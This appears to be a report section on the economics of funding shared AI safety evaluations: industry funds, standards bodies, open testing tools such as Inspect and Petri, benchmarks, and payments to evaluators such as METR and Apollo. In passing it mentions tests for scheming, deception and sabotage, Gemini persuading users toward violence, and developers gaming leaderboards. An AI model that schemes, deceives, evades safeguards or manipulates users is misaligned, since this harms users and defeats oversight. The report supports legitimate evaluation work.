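In October 2023, the Forum's founders and several philanthropic donors also committed over $10 million to a separate research fund, the AI Safety Fund, according to OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023). Its main purpose was to pay independent researchers to develop new tests of dangerous capabilities and new methods of red teaming (searching for a system's weaknesses by attacking it).

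The philanthropic donors were the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Neither the announcement nor the Forum's later annual report gave the companies' share of the money. The standard theory predicts that outside gifts mostly replace contributions that companies would have made themselves, but the published total alone cannot show whether these gifts did that or persuaded the companies to give more.

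Even if the companies had paid the whole $10 million, it would have been a very small expense. Alphabet's revenue for 2023 and Microsoft's for the financial year ending in June 2023 totaled about $519 billion, and $10 million is about 0.002% of that. OpenAI and Anthropic were much smaller, so an equal contribution would have been a larger sacrifice for them.

Revenue is a poor guide to what a company ought to give, because it doesn't measure how much useful testing the money could buy. It does show that the size of the fund was a choice, since either of the two largest donors could easily have paid for several such funds.

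#### Grants and a change of manager

The founders hired the Meridian Institute, a nonprofit, to run the fund, with advice from a committee of independent experts, company experts and experienced grantmakers. In June 2025 the institute announced that it was closing, and the Forum took over the fund. The Forum awarded the second round of grants in November 2025.

| Round | Recipients | Total | Average grant |
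|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | $4 million | about $333,000 |
| Second, November 2025 | 11 | over $5.2 million | about $473,000 |

The takeover maintained the funding but let the donors' trade association choose who builds tests of the donors' models. Thurnherr and colleagues' warning about conflicts of interest applies here, because a grantee that hopes for another grant has some reason to avoid a test that would embarrass the companies on the Forum's board. An advisory committee with real control over the choice of grants would reduce this problem.

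The fund has produced tests that many developers can use. One is SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about practical problems in virus research, some with original photographs and microscope images. It measures whether a model could help someone whose experiment isn't working. SecureBio makes the test available to safety teams, regulators and academic researchers, so companies that gave nothing to the fund can benefit too.

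Another grantee, Nemesys Insights, wrote about 1,000 prompts on bacterial weapons. It organised them by the steps an attacker would have to complete, so a developer can see where a model gives the most dangerous help. When the annual report appeared, Nemesys had not yet released the prompts, pending a review of whether publishing them would be dangerous. Paying for a test therefore doesn't guarantee that other developers can use it soon.

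#### Little new money

According to the 2023 announcement, the founders expected further contributions from other partners. The annual report, published about two years later, describes a $12 million fund, so the total had grown by less than $2 million. It lists the same four companies and philanthropic donors, except that Schmidt Sciences, Eric Schmidt's philanthropic organisation, replaces Schmidt himself.

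Amazon and Meta are not on the list, although both pay fees to the Forum. They may have decided that the founders' money was enough, or nobody may have asked them to give. Their safety teams can still use the virology test without having paid for it. But the Forum's staff now run the fund, so Amazon's and Meta's fees may help cover its running costs.

The two rounds of grants total a little over $9.2 million, which leaves less than $2.8 million before the costs of running the fund. The Forum's executive director says more than $10 million has been allocated, which would leave less than $2 million. The Forum plans to spend the rest on narrow research projects on urgent problems. At the pace of its first two years, the fund would run out within months unless its donors gave again.

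The companies may have agreed to the original funding more readily because it helped them keep a promise. Earlier in 2023, the Forum's members had made voluntary commitments at the White House, including one to help outsiders find vulnerabilities in their systems. The Forum described the fund as an important part of fulfilling that commitment. A single large gift can satisfy such a promise, but it doesn't cover the continuing expense of keeping a test up to date. The fund is therefore good evidence that public pressure can start joint funding, though weak evidence that companies will continue it.

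### Bodies with wider membership

MLCommons, the association behind the AILuminate benchmark, has more than 125 members and affiliates, including technology companies and universities. It ran well-known speed tests of AI hardware before it began to work on safety. Chip makers can advertise a good result on a speed test, so they had a commercial reason to support the association. MLCommons therefore already had members, staff and rules for running tests when it added safety benchmarks.

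AILuminate relied on staff time as well as money, so even a small developer such as Cohere could make a useful contribution. Sponsors can choose to appear in the published results, which helps with fundraising but makes the results less complete. A developer that expects a poor grade has less reason to sponsor the benchmark or appear in it. If three of ten developers expect poor grades and stay out, the published table will make the industry look safer than it is. MLCommons could avoid this by testing every public model whether or not its maker paid, but it would then have less to offer sponsors.

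Singapore's government set up the AI Verify Foundation in 2023 to develop free, open-source testing tools. The foundation has two levels of membership. A small group of premier members, which at the start included Google, IBM and Microsoft, pays to help set its direction. A much larger group of general members can use and improve the tools, which anyone can download.

Government backing makes the foundation less dependent on any one company. If Google and Microsoft left, Singapore could still maintain the tools, whereas the Frontier Model Forum would have no other regular income if its members stopped paying. Government backing also makes the foundation weaker evidence that developers would pay for shared testing voluntarily.

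#### Tiers in the Agentic AI Foundation

Membership tiers can attract many more organisations when they have a clear business reason to join. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) launched in December 2025 and had 305 members by October 22, 2026. It develops technical standards that let AI agents work with other software and with each other, but it does not test models for safety.

The foundation announced 7 Gold, 33 Silver and 18 Associate members who joined in its latest quarter, a total of 58, although it also gives the number of newcomers as 60. The Gold members include Ant Group, Royal Bank of Canada and the Gates Foundation. Many of the Silver members are small software companies, and the Associate members are mostly universities, nonprofits and public bodies.

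Some companies joined at a higher tier than much larger ones. Vercel and Vultr joined as Gold members, while Dell and SoftBank joined as Silver. Vercel and Vultr sell the infrastructure that agents run on, so they may have more to gain from influencing the standards. When members choose their own tier, their fees partly reflect how much they care about the work, which a formula based on revenue would not account for.

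With hypothetical annual fees of $100,000 for Gold members, $10,000 for Silver members and nothing for Associate members, the 58 newcomers would bring in $1.03 million a year, 68% of it from the seven Gold members. The other 51 would matter more for their use of the standards than for their fees, because a standard becomes more valuable as more organisations adopt it.

Shared safety tests have less commercial appeal. A company whose agent cannot connect to its customers' software will lose sales, so it has an immediate reason to help write the standard, whereas a company that skips a test for bioweapons knowledge may lose nothing for years. The Agentic AI Foundation therefore shows that tiers can bring very different organisations into one body, but not that 305 organisations would pay for safety testing.

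### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a more ambitious body. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US organisation that would test the most powerful models before release. He suggested basing it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American brokerage firms and charges them fees. The three companies have held working-group meetings since July, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】Anthropic、OpenAI及Google擬合作成立AI產業安全標準機構* (2026).

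At first, the plan seemed likely to have government support. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported on July 20 that the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator with input from industry. Three days later, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggested that the industry and the administration could soon agree on one.

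A draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026) adds that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and NVIDIA's Jensen Huang had publicly opposed the idea. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government went any further.

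OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it was working with Anthropic and Google, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported. Most of the details come from unnamed people who spoke to The Information, a technology news outlet. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported on September 24 that the companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the group by the end of the year or in early 2027.

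As of December 2026, the Authority is best described as a plan. A news aggregator reported a formal launch in October, but no company statement or major news report appears to confirm it. The working group had discussed possible leaders, including former US Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice, and possible scientific advisers, including METR's founder, Beth Barnes. It had not yet approached some of these candidates.

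#### Functions and possible sources of money

李 describes four proposed functions. Some would produce services that the Authority could refuse to non-payers, and others would produce rules that anyone could read and follow.

| Proposed function | Could it charge users? |
|---|---|
| Supporting outside tests before a model's release | Yes, for each model |
| Certifying independent auditors | Yes, by charging the auditors |
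| Writing rules for reporting safety incidents | No, once the rules are public |
| Defining what developers must do to keep their voluntary promises | No, once the definitions are public |

The largest open question about cost is whether the Authority would run tests itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, already tests some frontier models. Some members of the working group think CAISI lacks the resources for increasingly complex tests and want to give it more. A body that writes rules could manage with a few dozen staff, but a body that tests every major model would also need specialists, secure environments and a lot of computing power.

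Hassabis wrote that the organisation would need substantial funding, mostly from industry, to attract skilled people and pay for large-scale tests. The published accounts of the three companies' plan don't include a budget or a fee rule. The Frontier Model Forum's $3 million a year would not cover the kind of tests Hassabis described, so the founders would have to pay far more than they have disclosed spending on joint work.

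The comparison with FINRA is weakest on whether members can leave. Brokerage firms that deal with the American public generally have to belong to FINRA, so they can't avoid its fees by leaving. A developer could leave the Authority at any time unless a law, a large customer or an insurer required it to stay. The companies have not said what enforcement powers the Authority would have.

#### Companies outside at the start

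The companies have not settled the rules for membership. The Authority would decide which models are advanced enough to need evaluation, and people familiar with the plan expect Meta and many developers of open models to be outside the first round. The standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Cohere's chief executive has accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel".

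Companies outside the Authority could still benefit from its certification scheme without having paid to set it up. For example, Meta and NVIDIA, which both signed the White House commitment on outside auditors, might hire auditors that the Authority had certified. Charging auditors for certification would recover some of the setup cost from such companies, because auditors would pass the fee on to their clients.

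In Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl's experiment, players were often unwilling to create an organisation that let others benefit without paying. The three companies' plan to start without Meta suggests they may be more tolerant of this, but meetings cost them little. Their reaction to the first large bill would be a better test.

There may also be a financial reason to start with a small group. Suppose six companies would pay at most $0.5 million, $1 million, $3 million, $5 million, $8 million and $10 million a year for a joint body. If every member pays the same fee, a higher fee means fewer members but can raise more money.

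| Equal annual fee | Companies willing to pay | Total raised |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 million | 6 | $3 million |
| $1 million | 5 | $5 million |
| $3 million | 4 | $12 million |
| $5 million | 3 | $15 million |
| $8 million | 2 | $16 million |

The figures are invented, but they show how the same industry could support both a cheap forum with six members and a much more expensive authority with three. The example leaves out one disadvantage of a small group. Each company may be willing to pay less if its main rivals avoid the same tests.

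Unequal fees could keep all six companies and raise up to $27.5 million if each paid the most it was willing to pay. The largest contributor would then pay 20 times as much as the smallest. If the Authority copied the Forum's rule of one director per member, those two contributors would have the same number of votes.

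## Free tools, benchmarks and contributions in kind

Joint bodies have to agree on fees, votes and membership before they can pay for anything, but a single party can build a tool and give it away without such an agreement. Governments, developers and charities have each released free tools for AI testing, and they have different reasons to continue doing so.

### Who pays for Inspect and who writes it

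Inspect is the British AI Security Institute's free program for testing AI models. According to UK AISI's *Inspect*, a test has three parts: a table of questions with target answers or grading guidance, a "solver" that puts each question to the model, and a "scorer" that marks the result. In one example, Hannah moves a sweater from a bucket to the pantry after Noah has left, and the model must say where Hannah will look for it. Users can run the same test on a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google by changing one name in a command, without rewriting it for each developer.

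British taxpayers paid for the original work. A team led by J.J. Allaire at the Institute wrote the program, and the Institute released it in May 2024 under a licence that lets anyone use or change it. Anyone can also propose a change, called a pull request, to the official version. Ecosyste.ms' *inspect-ai*, a page of statistics about the project, records 1,613 pull requests from 155 accounts up to about September 2025.

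| Who proposed the changes | Pull requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Two accounts in Allaire's name | 655 | 41% |
| The next most active account | 345 | 21% |
| The other 12 of the 15 most active accounts | 316 | 20% |
| About 140 other accounts | 297 | 18% |

At least six of the 15 most active accounts have the initials of the Institute or a government department in their names, and none has the name of an AI developer. But most account names don't reveal an employer, so the figures can't show how much code the developers' staff wrote. In 2024 AISI said that more than 50 people had contributed, including some from "frontier labs" that it did not name. By June 2026 the number had passed 240, according to UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*. A few people may still have done most of the work, since accounts outside the top 15 had proposed only about two changes each on average.

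Companies also supply separate add-ons. A UK AISI list from February 2026 has 20 of them. The Institute supplied six and Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that Allaire founded, supplied seven. Anthropic, Hugging Face and the chip company Groq supplied one each.

In its 2026 account, the Institute names evaluators and other governments as users of Inspect, but no developers. METR built its testing platform on Inspect. The clearest case of a developer relying on Inspect is Anthropic, whose testing tool Petri is built on it, according to The Decoder.

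Adopting a free tool still has drawbacks. *Apollo is adopting Inspect* describes how Apollo Research, an evaluator, replaced its own software with Inspect after a three-month trial. Apollo expected to spend weeks converting its old tests, lose control over major design decisions and wait longer for new features. It switched because Inspect would offer features that Apollo would have needed months to build, and because partners could run Apollo's tests more easily if everyone used the same program. Apollo also trusted the Institute's team to maintain the software for at least a few years. An organisation without that trust might sensibly keep paying for its own version.

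### A developer's tool moves to a nonprofit

In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, a tool that uses one AI model as an "auditor" to put the tested model through simulated situations. Another model acts as a "judge" and scores the transcripts for deception, flattery of the user and other bad behaviour. *Petri* (2025) describes a first trial on 14 leading models with 111 starting instructions.

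Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. The company says the British Institute made Petri a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research. The Institute had given Anthropic a base to build on, and Anthropic gave it a test in return. They made this exchange without a fee rule, and neither had to trust the other to pay later.

In May 2026 Anthropic transferred the AI test tool Petri to Meridian Labs, which now develops it (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Anthropic said it did this because people would see the results as more neutral and credible if no AI company controlled the tool. This is plausible, since OpenAI or Google would hesitate to publish scores from a test that a competitor could change at will.

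The announcement doesn't say who will pay Meridian for the work. If Anthropic pays, it will be funding a tool it no longer controls. If it doesn't, the transfer also gives it a respectable way to stop supporting a tool that others depend on. Either way, Petri now depends on a nonprofit whose founder also created Inspect, so a funding problem at Meridian could affect both tools.

### What the giver gets back

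Users who pay nothing can improve a tool. An Institute engineer said that bug reports and requests from people using Inspect's ready-made tests had been very useful in deciding how to develop the program. By about September 2025, 192 accounts had submitted 496 problem reports or requests. Without them, the Institute would have had to find many of the faults itself.

Organisations that give away evaluation tools also gain influence over what others measure. OpenUK's *Case study UK AI Safety Institute* (2024) says that releasing the platform made the Institute a leader whose standards other organisations follow, though OpenUK exists to promote open technology, so its approval is to be expected. This influence has commercial value for a developer. A company whose models rarely flatter users would benefit if a test for flattery became popular, and could encourage this by giving away a good one.

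Free software can also help with recruitment. The main senior engineer of Inspect Evals, Inspect's library of ready-made tests, started as a volunteer in July 2024 and was working under contract by January 2025.

These private gains can decide whether a developer builds a tool or waits for someone else to build it. Suppose a tool costs 10 and is worth 7 to a developer for its own testing. If outside improvements are worth another 2 to the developer, and reputation and recruitment another 2, it gains 1 by building the tool and giving it away. But much of the publicity comes at launch, while maintenance costs recur every year. If reputation and recruitment were worth nothing in the second year and the other figures stayed the same, the developer would stop maintaining the tool.

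### When a sponsor cuts back

Inspect Evals shows what can happen when a sponsor's money falls short. The Institute launched it in November 2024 with Canada's Vector Institute and the British nonprofit Arcadia Impact, and began paying Arcadia to run it in January 2025. By September 2025 it had more than 90 tests, and its users included the research organisation RAND, METR and the US government's CAISI.

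More users and contributors meant more code to check and more faults to fix. Arcadia Impact asked the Institute to pay for the equivalent of three full-time staff, up from 1.5, but got enough for 1.2, partly because a new rule required the £53,000 contract for September to November to include value-added tax. Arcadia estimated that it needed at least 68 hours of engineering time to answer most contributors within a few days, and it expected to have less than 45.

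Arcadia then asked for $50,000 on Manifund, a website where chosen individuals give away money on donors' behalf. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, gave $10,000 from his allocation. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave the last $20,000. Both said that a larger funder should take over. No AI developer appears as a donor in Arcadia's account.

With the extra money, Arcadia's three-month budget was £90,000, enough for about three staff. A full year at that rate would cost about £360,000, or roughly $480,000, slightly less than the $500,000 a year that each member of the Frontier Model Forum appears to pay. Any one of those companies could therefore have funded the whole library.

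The library survived and had more than 200 tests by June 2026. The Institute remained its main funder but gave too little, which it blamed on its budget. The $50,000 shortfall threatened a collection that two governments used, and users had already complained of slow replies and tests that failed without warning. In an undated comment, Jay, the project's head of technology, wrote that Arcadia was restructuring and that he was unsure how this would turn out.

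A free licence limits the damage when a sponsor leaves, because anyone can copy the code and continue developing it, but it provides no money for that work. Test software also needs more upkeep than its size suggests, because an update to a program it relies on can break a test or change its results without anyone noticing.

### Access, staff time and credits

Developers often contribute things other than money or code. Google DeepMind has let the UK AI Security Institute test its most capable models since November 2023. *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) describes a wider agreement under which the company shares models, data and ideas, and its staff do joint research with the Institute. One joint project is on ways to monitor the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. The company did not give a monetary value for these contributions.

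Such contributions may be worth more than cash, because the Institute couldn't buy access to an unreleased Gemini model from anyone else. They are also easier to withdraw than free tools. A developer can end access to a model or move its researchers to another project, but it can't take back a tool it has released under a free licence.

Britain's autumn 2026 spending package put a price on some contributions in kind. The government announced an extra £120 million for the Institute, according to CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding*, and £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab. OpenAI and Anthropic promised the lab up to £200 million more. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, a reprint of the government's statement, gives the details:

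| Contributor | What the lab receives | Stated value |
|---|---|---|
| British government | Money | £100 million |
| OpenAI | Computing and model credits, access to its most capable relevant models | £100 million |
| Anthropic | Model credits, access and technical support | Up to £100 million |
| Google DeepMind | Joint research and possible access to models | None given |

None of the £200 million goes to the Institute. The lab will mainly use AI models rather than test them, and its first tasks are to detect outbreaks earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. The companies' promises are therefore evidence that developers will make large contributions in kind to safety work, but not that they will do so for shared evaluations.

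A credit also usually costs the giver less than its face value. Suppose a company spends £40 on computing to supply model use that it sells for £100. If it has spare capacity, £100 million of credits costs it at most £40 million, and less if the lab doesn't use them all. If its computers are full, it has to turn away paying customers, and the cost is closer to £100 million. Credits may also be worth less than their face value to the lab. If it would have bought only £30 million of model use with its own money, the other £70 million may be worth little to it. It also can't use credits to pay biologists.

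Credits help pay for running safety tests, a cost that sharing tools and benchmarks does little to reduce. But OpenAI's credits only pay for running OpenAI's models, so an evaluator that relied on credits would find it easiest to test models from the companies that gave the most.

### Whether public money replaces company money

The contribution model predicts that public money replaces private spending. Inspect, the government's software, partly fits that prediction, because Apollo stopped developing its own software once Inspect was good enough.

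However, Apollo also offered to help improve Inspect, and Anthropic built Petri on top of it. The model doesn't account for this because it treats all contributions as interchangeable. A program for running tests and the tests it runs are complements. A good program makes tests more worth writing because more people can run them. Public money is more likely to attract company work when it funds infrastructure that other tools need, and more likely to replace that work when it funds something companies were already making.

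If public funding had been discouraging companies from contributing, a cut should have led some of them to contribute. When the Institute's contract fell short in 2025, individuals filled the gap and no company did so publicly. This is only weak evidence against such an effect, because the sum was small and the gap lasted three months.

The 2026 package is harder to interpret. The government and the companies announced their contributions together, so the public money may have attracted the credits, or the companies may have planned to offer something similar anyway. The companies gave their credits to a lab that will use their products, while the Institute, which tests those products, received public money. techUK, a trade body for technology companies, had asked the government to give the Institute more money, according to its *Budget Bytes* (2026). Companies have an obvious interest in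 taxpayers paying for tests that they would otherwise have to fund, although techUK's stated reason was the Institute's expertise and influence abroad.

Public money can also be unpredictable. Months before the £120 million announcement, the charity Founders Pledge warned that political support for the Institute's work was weakening. If the government had cut the funding, companies that relied on its testing would have had little time to find a replacement.

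### FrontierMath and its sponsor

A company that pays for a shared benchmark may learn more from it than its rivals do. FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI, tests ability rather than safety, but a safety benchmark could have the same kind of sponsor. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists OpenAI as a partner in developing the benchmark in 2024 and 2025 and in auditing its data in 2026. The page gives no amount for OpenAI's contribution, but it lists a $70,000 grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving for improvements to FrontierMath.

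OpenAI's role became widely known in December 2024, when the company announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems. Earlier models had solved about 2%. Critics objected that OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, and that some of the mathematicians who wrote them hadn't known who was paying. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI replied that the institute should have been more open, but that its contract had barred it from revealing the partnership until around o3's launch. He said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train its models on the problems, and that Epoch AI was keeping a separate set that OpenAI couldn't see.

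A developer that sponsors a benchmark and promises not to train on its problems can still gain an advantage from access to them. It can privately test several versions of its model and release the one that scores best. It can also see which kinds of problem its model fails and collect similar ones for training. Problems that the sponsor has never seen are a better safeguard than a promise, because outsiders can check whether the model does much worse on them.

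Epoch AI now commits to disclosing sponsorship and data-access agreements with industry, and says it prefers projects where it has full editorial independence. Rivals have used FrontierMath despite the dispute. In 2026 Epoch AI worked with Google DeepMind to evaluate one of DeepMind's mathematics systems on the benchmark.

### Private testing in Chatbot Arena

A developer can also gain an advantage on a benchmark without owning any of the questions. Chatbot Arena ranks models by the votes of visitors, who type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and choose the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argued that the site's rules favoured a few large developers, who could test many versions privately and publish only the best result. According to the paper, Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing its Llama 4 models. Google and OpenAI had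 each received about a fifth of all the site's data by the paper's estimate, while 83 open-weight models together had received about 30%.

Choosing the best of many results raises a score even if no version is better than the others. Suppose 27 versions are equally good, but their measured scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 5 points. On average, the highest score will be about 10 points above the true level. A small developer that can afford to test only one version doesn't get this boost.

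LMArena, which ran the site, replied that the study contained factual errors. It said that every developer was welcome to submit more models, and that one company's choice to run more tests didn't mean others were treated unfairly. It also said that votes collected after a model's release would gradually remove the effect of luck. But an equal right to submit models helps a company more if it can afford to make 27 of them, and new votes don't remove what a developer has learned from the data. Several of the study's contributors worked at Cohere, a smaller developer whose models competed on the site, so the critics had an interest in the outcome too.

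### The case for and against private benchmarks

The main argument for keeping a benchmark's questions secret is that models may otherwise see the answers in training. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, cite a case in which GPT-4 solved all ten older problems from a programming contest site and none of ten recent ones. But secrecy is harder to maintain when testing AI models than when examining people. A student may remember a few questions, but an evaluator who tests a model through a developer's servers has to send the developer every question in full, and the developer may keep a copy.

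Economic theory gives another reason to keep part of a test hidden. A developer that doesn't know exactly what a test will contain can't put all its effort into the few tasks that count. Truong and colleagues review several models in which hiding or randomising part of a test reduces gaming, though they note that disclosing the test can work better when developers respond by making real improvements.

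The main objection to private benchmarks is that they are hard to trust. Outsiders can't check whether a secret test measures what its owner claims, or whether its answer key contains errors. The owner may also sell access or advice to the companies it ranks, which gives it a reason to favour paying clients. If every owner keeps a separate secret test, a model can rank high on one and low on another, and outsiders can't find out why.

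Truong and colleagues therefore want benchmarks to keep their questions and answers private and publish their design, meaning what the test measures and the evidence that it does so. They point to the SAT, the American university entrance test, which publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. They also compare four AI evaluations:

| Evaluation | Are the questions secret? | Is the design public? |
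|---|---|---|
| HELM (Stanford University) | No | Largely |
| SEAL (the company Scale AI) | Yes | Only in outline |
| Face recognition test (a US government institute) | Yes | Partly |
| Chatbot Arena | Partly, because users keep writing new ones | Partly |

The proposal rests on theory and case studies, and nobody has yet shown that benchmarks of this kind are harder to game over several years. It also does not specify which developers may see the private part. Most of FrontierMath's problems were hidden from the public, and the dispute arose because one developer could see them. A benchmark with several sponsors would need to withhold the questions from all of them, as MLCommons does with AILuminate's official prompts.

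### A shared format for $63,000

Some shared infrastructure, such as a data standard, costs very little. Developers, academics and governments publish test results in reports, papers and rankings that have no common format. Two groups can run the same benchmark on the same model and get different scores, and if neither recorded its settings, readers can't tell why. The EvalEval Coalition, which has about 400 members, wrote a data standard for recording these details, and CAISI has adopted it.

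Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) records a $63,000 grant to the coalition to fund Eval Cards, a public website where people can read and compare results in the new format. The grant is about an eighth of one Forum member's apparent annual fee. It came from Founders Pledge's fund for global catastrophic risks. Hugging Face, the University of Edinburgh and the research group EleutherAI host the coalition. The full cost is higher than the grant, which pays for the website but not for the work that members put into the standard.

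Any large developer could have paid $63,000 alone, as the theory of one dominant contributor would predict. But a developer gains little from a website that makes its models easier to compare with its rivals', especially if it expects its own to look worse. Investors sometimes pay for this kind of work instead. *Advancing Open Source AI Through Benchmarks and Bold Experimentation* (Radovanovic and Bornstein, 2025) announced grants from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz to projects including the benchmarks SWE-Bench and ARC Prize.

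The website will be useful only if evaluators and developers supply their results. Doing so takes staff time and may expose an embarrassing score, so the website, which the grant pays for, is the easier part of the project.

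## Payments to outside evaluators

Anyone can download a free test, but a developer that wants outsiders to examine its training methods or unreleased models needs evaluators it can trust with them. Few organisations can do this work, and some of them serve several large developers. Donors cover much of the cost and individual developers pay for some of the rest, although the large developers that use the same evaluator could fund it jointly.

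### METR's rules and its donors

METR says that it has not accepted funding from AI companies. It is funded by donations, apart from a small contract to advise the European AI Office on assessing the risk of losing control of AI. METR's *Featured Research* adds that METR takes no compensation for its risk assessments, which include tests of new models, reviews of developers' own risk reports and investigations of incidents. Companies do give METR access to their models and many free tokens, which it uses for evaluations and for its own research and engineering.

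METR now refuses any donation made by, or at the direction of, an employee of a frontier AI company. Barnes had earlier written in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR would accept donations from developers' employees, as long as the donors were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding.

METR's first large grant came through The Audacious Project, a group of donors organised by TED. *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (METR, 2024) explains that METR would test whether models can act as autonomous agents, while the research organisation RAND concentrated on misuse. Later supporters include The Pew Charitable Trusts, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and Britain's AI Security Institute. The Packard Foundation and Schmidt Sciences also give to METR, which refuses the industry's money, and are listed as donors to the industry's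 own fund, the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund.

In August 2026 METR announced about $71 million in commitments over six months, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024, according to CNBC (2026). The $71 million is nearly six times the size of the AI Safety Fund. METR's list of supporters doesn't include amounts, so it doesn't show who made these commitments. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* converts the sum to $142 million a year, but commitments can cover several years of work, and METR may not raise as much in the next six months.

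METR is now shorter of people than of money, according to its chief executive, Beth Barnes. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that she told Business Insider this when METR had around 35 employees and was advertising salaries of up to $503,000. Even if METR paid 50 people that top salary, its wage bill would be about $25 million a year, and $71 million would cover it for almost three years. More money from developers might simply raise salaries, and it would not quickly produce more evaluations unless some of it paid for training new evaluators.

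### Evaluators with other sources of income

Apollo Research tests models for scheming, or pursuing hidden goals while appearing to cooperate. Its *Scheming research* lists assessments it contributed to system cards, the documents developers publish about new models. In July 2026, for example, Apollo assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception and sabotage. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* says outside teams have tested early versions of its models since GPT-4. It is unclear how much of Apollo's income comes from the developers it assesses, so its financial independence is harder to judge than METR's.

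Vals AI, a for-profit company, builds benchmarks that measure how well models do the work of particular industries. It grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August, CNBC reports. Investors can fund such growth faster than most charities can, but they expect Vals AI to earn the money back from customers. The company has a reason to keep those customers happy if they are developers, and a reason to be strict if they are banks or law firms choosing between models.

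In September 2026, Anthropic announced that it would pay Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, to have staff work inside Anthropic and test its safeguards and its models' values. Anthropic said it was funding the work because the work was urgent, but that it thought long-term funding "should come from pooled or government sources." It was also talking to METR and other nonprofits that planned to pay for their own pilot projects.

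Donors pay for smaller projects too, and rich developers can benefit from them. Founders Pledge gave $500,000 to FAR.AI, a nonprofit that had found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence, though it refused when asked directly. Google then built its own manipulation tests and reduced Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. Founders Pledge gave another $200,000 to Apart Research for six months of work on manipulation. The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving gave Epoch AI $600,000 for computing in July 2026 and $22.7 million for general support in October.

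These donations fit the economists' prediction that outside money can replace contributions from the companies that benefit. At METR the replacement is complete, because its rule prevents developers from paying for its work. But donations also keep the evaluator from depending on developers' fees, which developers' own money could not do.

### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

On September 12, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On November 16, the company signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks, and the newsletter thezvi gives more of the agreements' terms.

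| Assessor | What it will examine | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Two reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | Its findings, after redactions |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |
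| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Findings as the work progresses, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's first assessment will last six weeks. OpenAI may redact confidential information from the reports. Apollo's agreement doesn't let OpenAI remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, but OpenAI can remove the evidence for that finding. Apollo may then explain how the redaction affects its conclusions.

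Apollo faces a tighter rule about what it learns from conversations. If an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system had been off for a week, Apollo could report this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently, for example from the system's logs. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo can talk to, though Apollo can suggest names.

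Under its policy, METR will work without a fee, as it did when it investigated the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI is giving Apollo and Transluce the computing power they need for their tests, but ITPro and NPR don't report whether Apollo, Transluce or Goodfire is also paid. thezvi thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work, since its main job is to help OpenAI's researchers improve their models. The newsletter also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

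Critics said the agreements fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). thezvi notes that none of the four projects addresses the most basic question, whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

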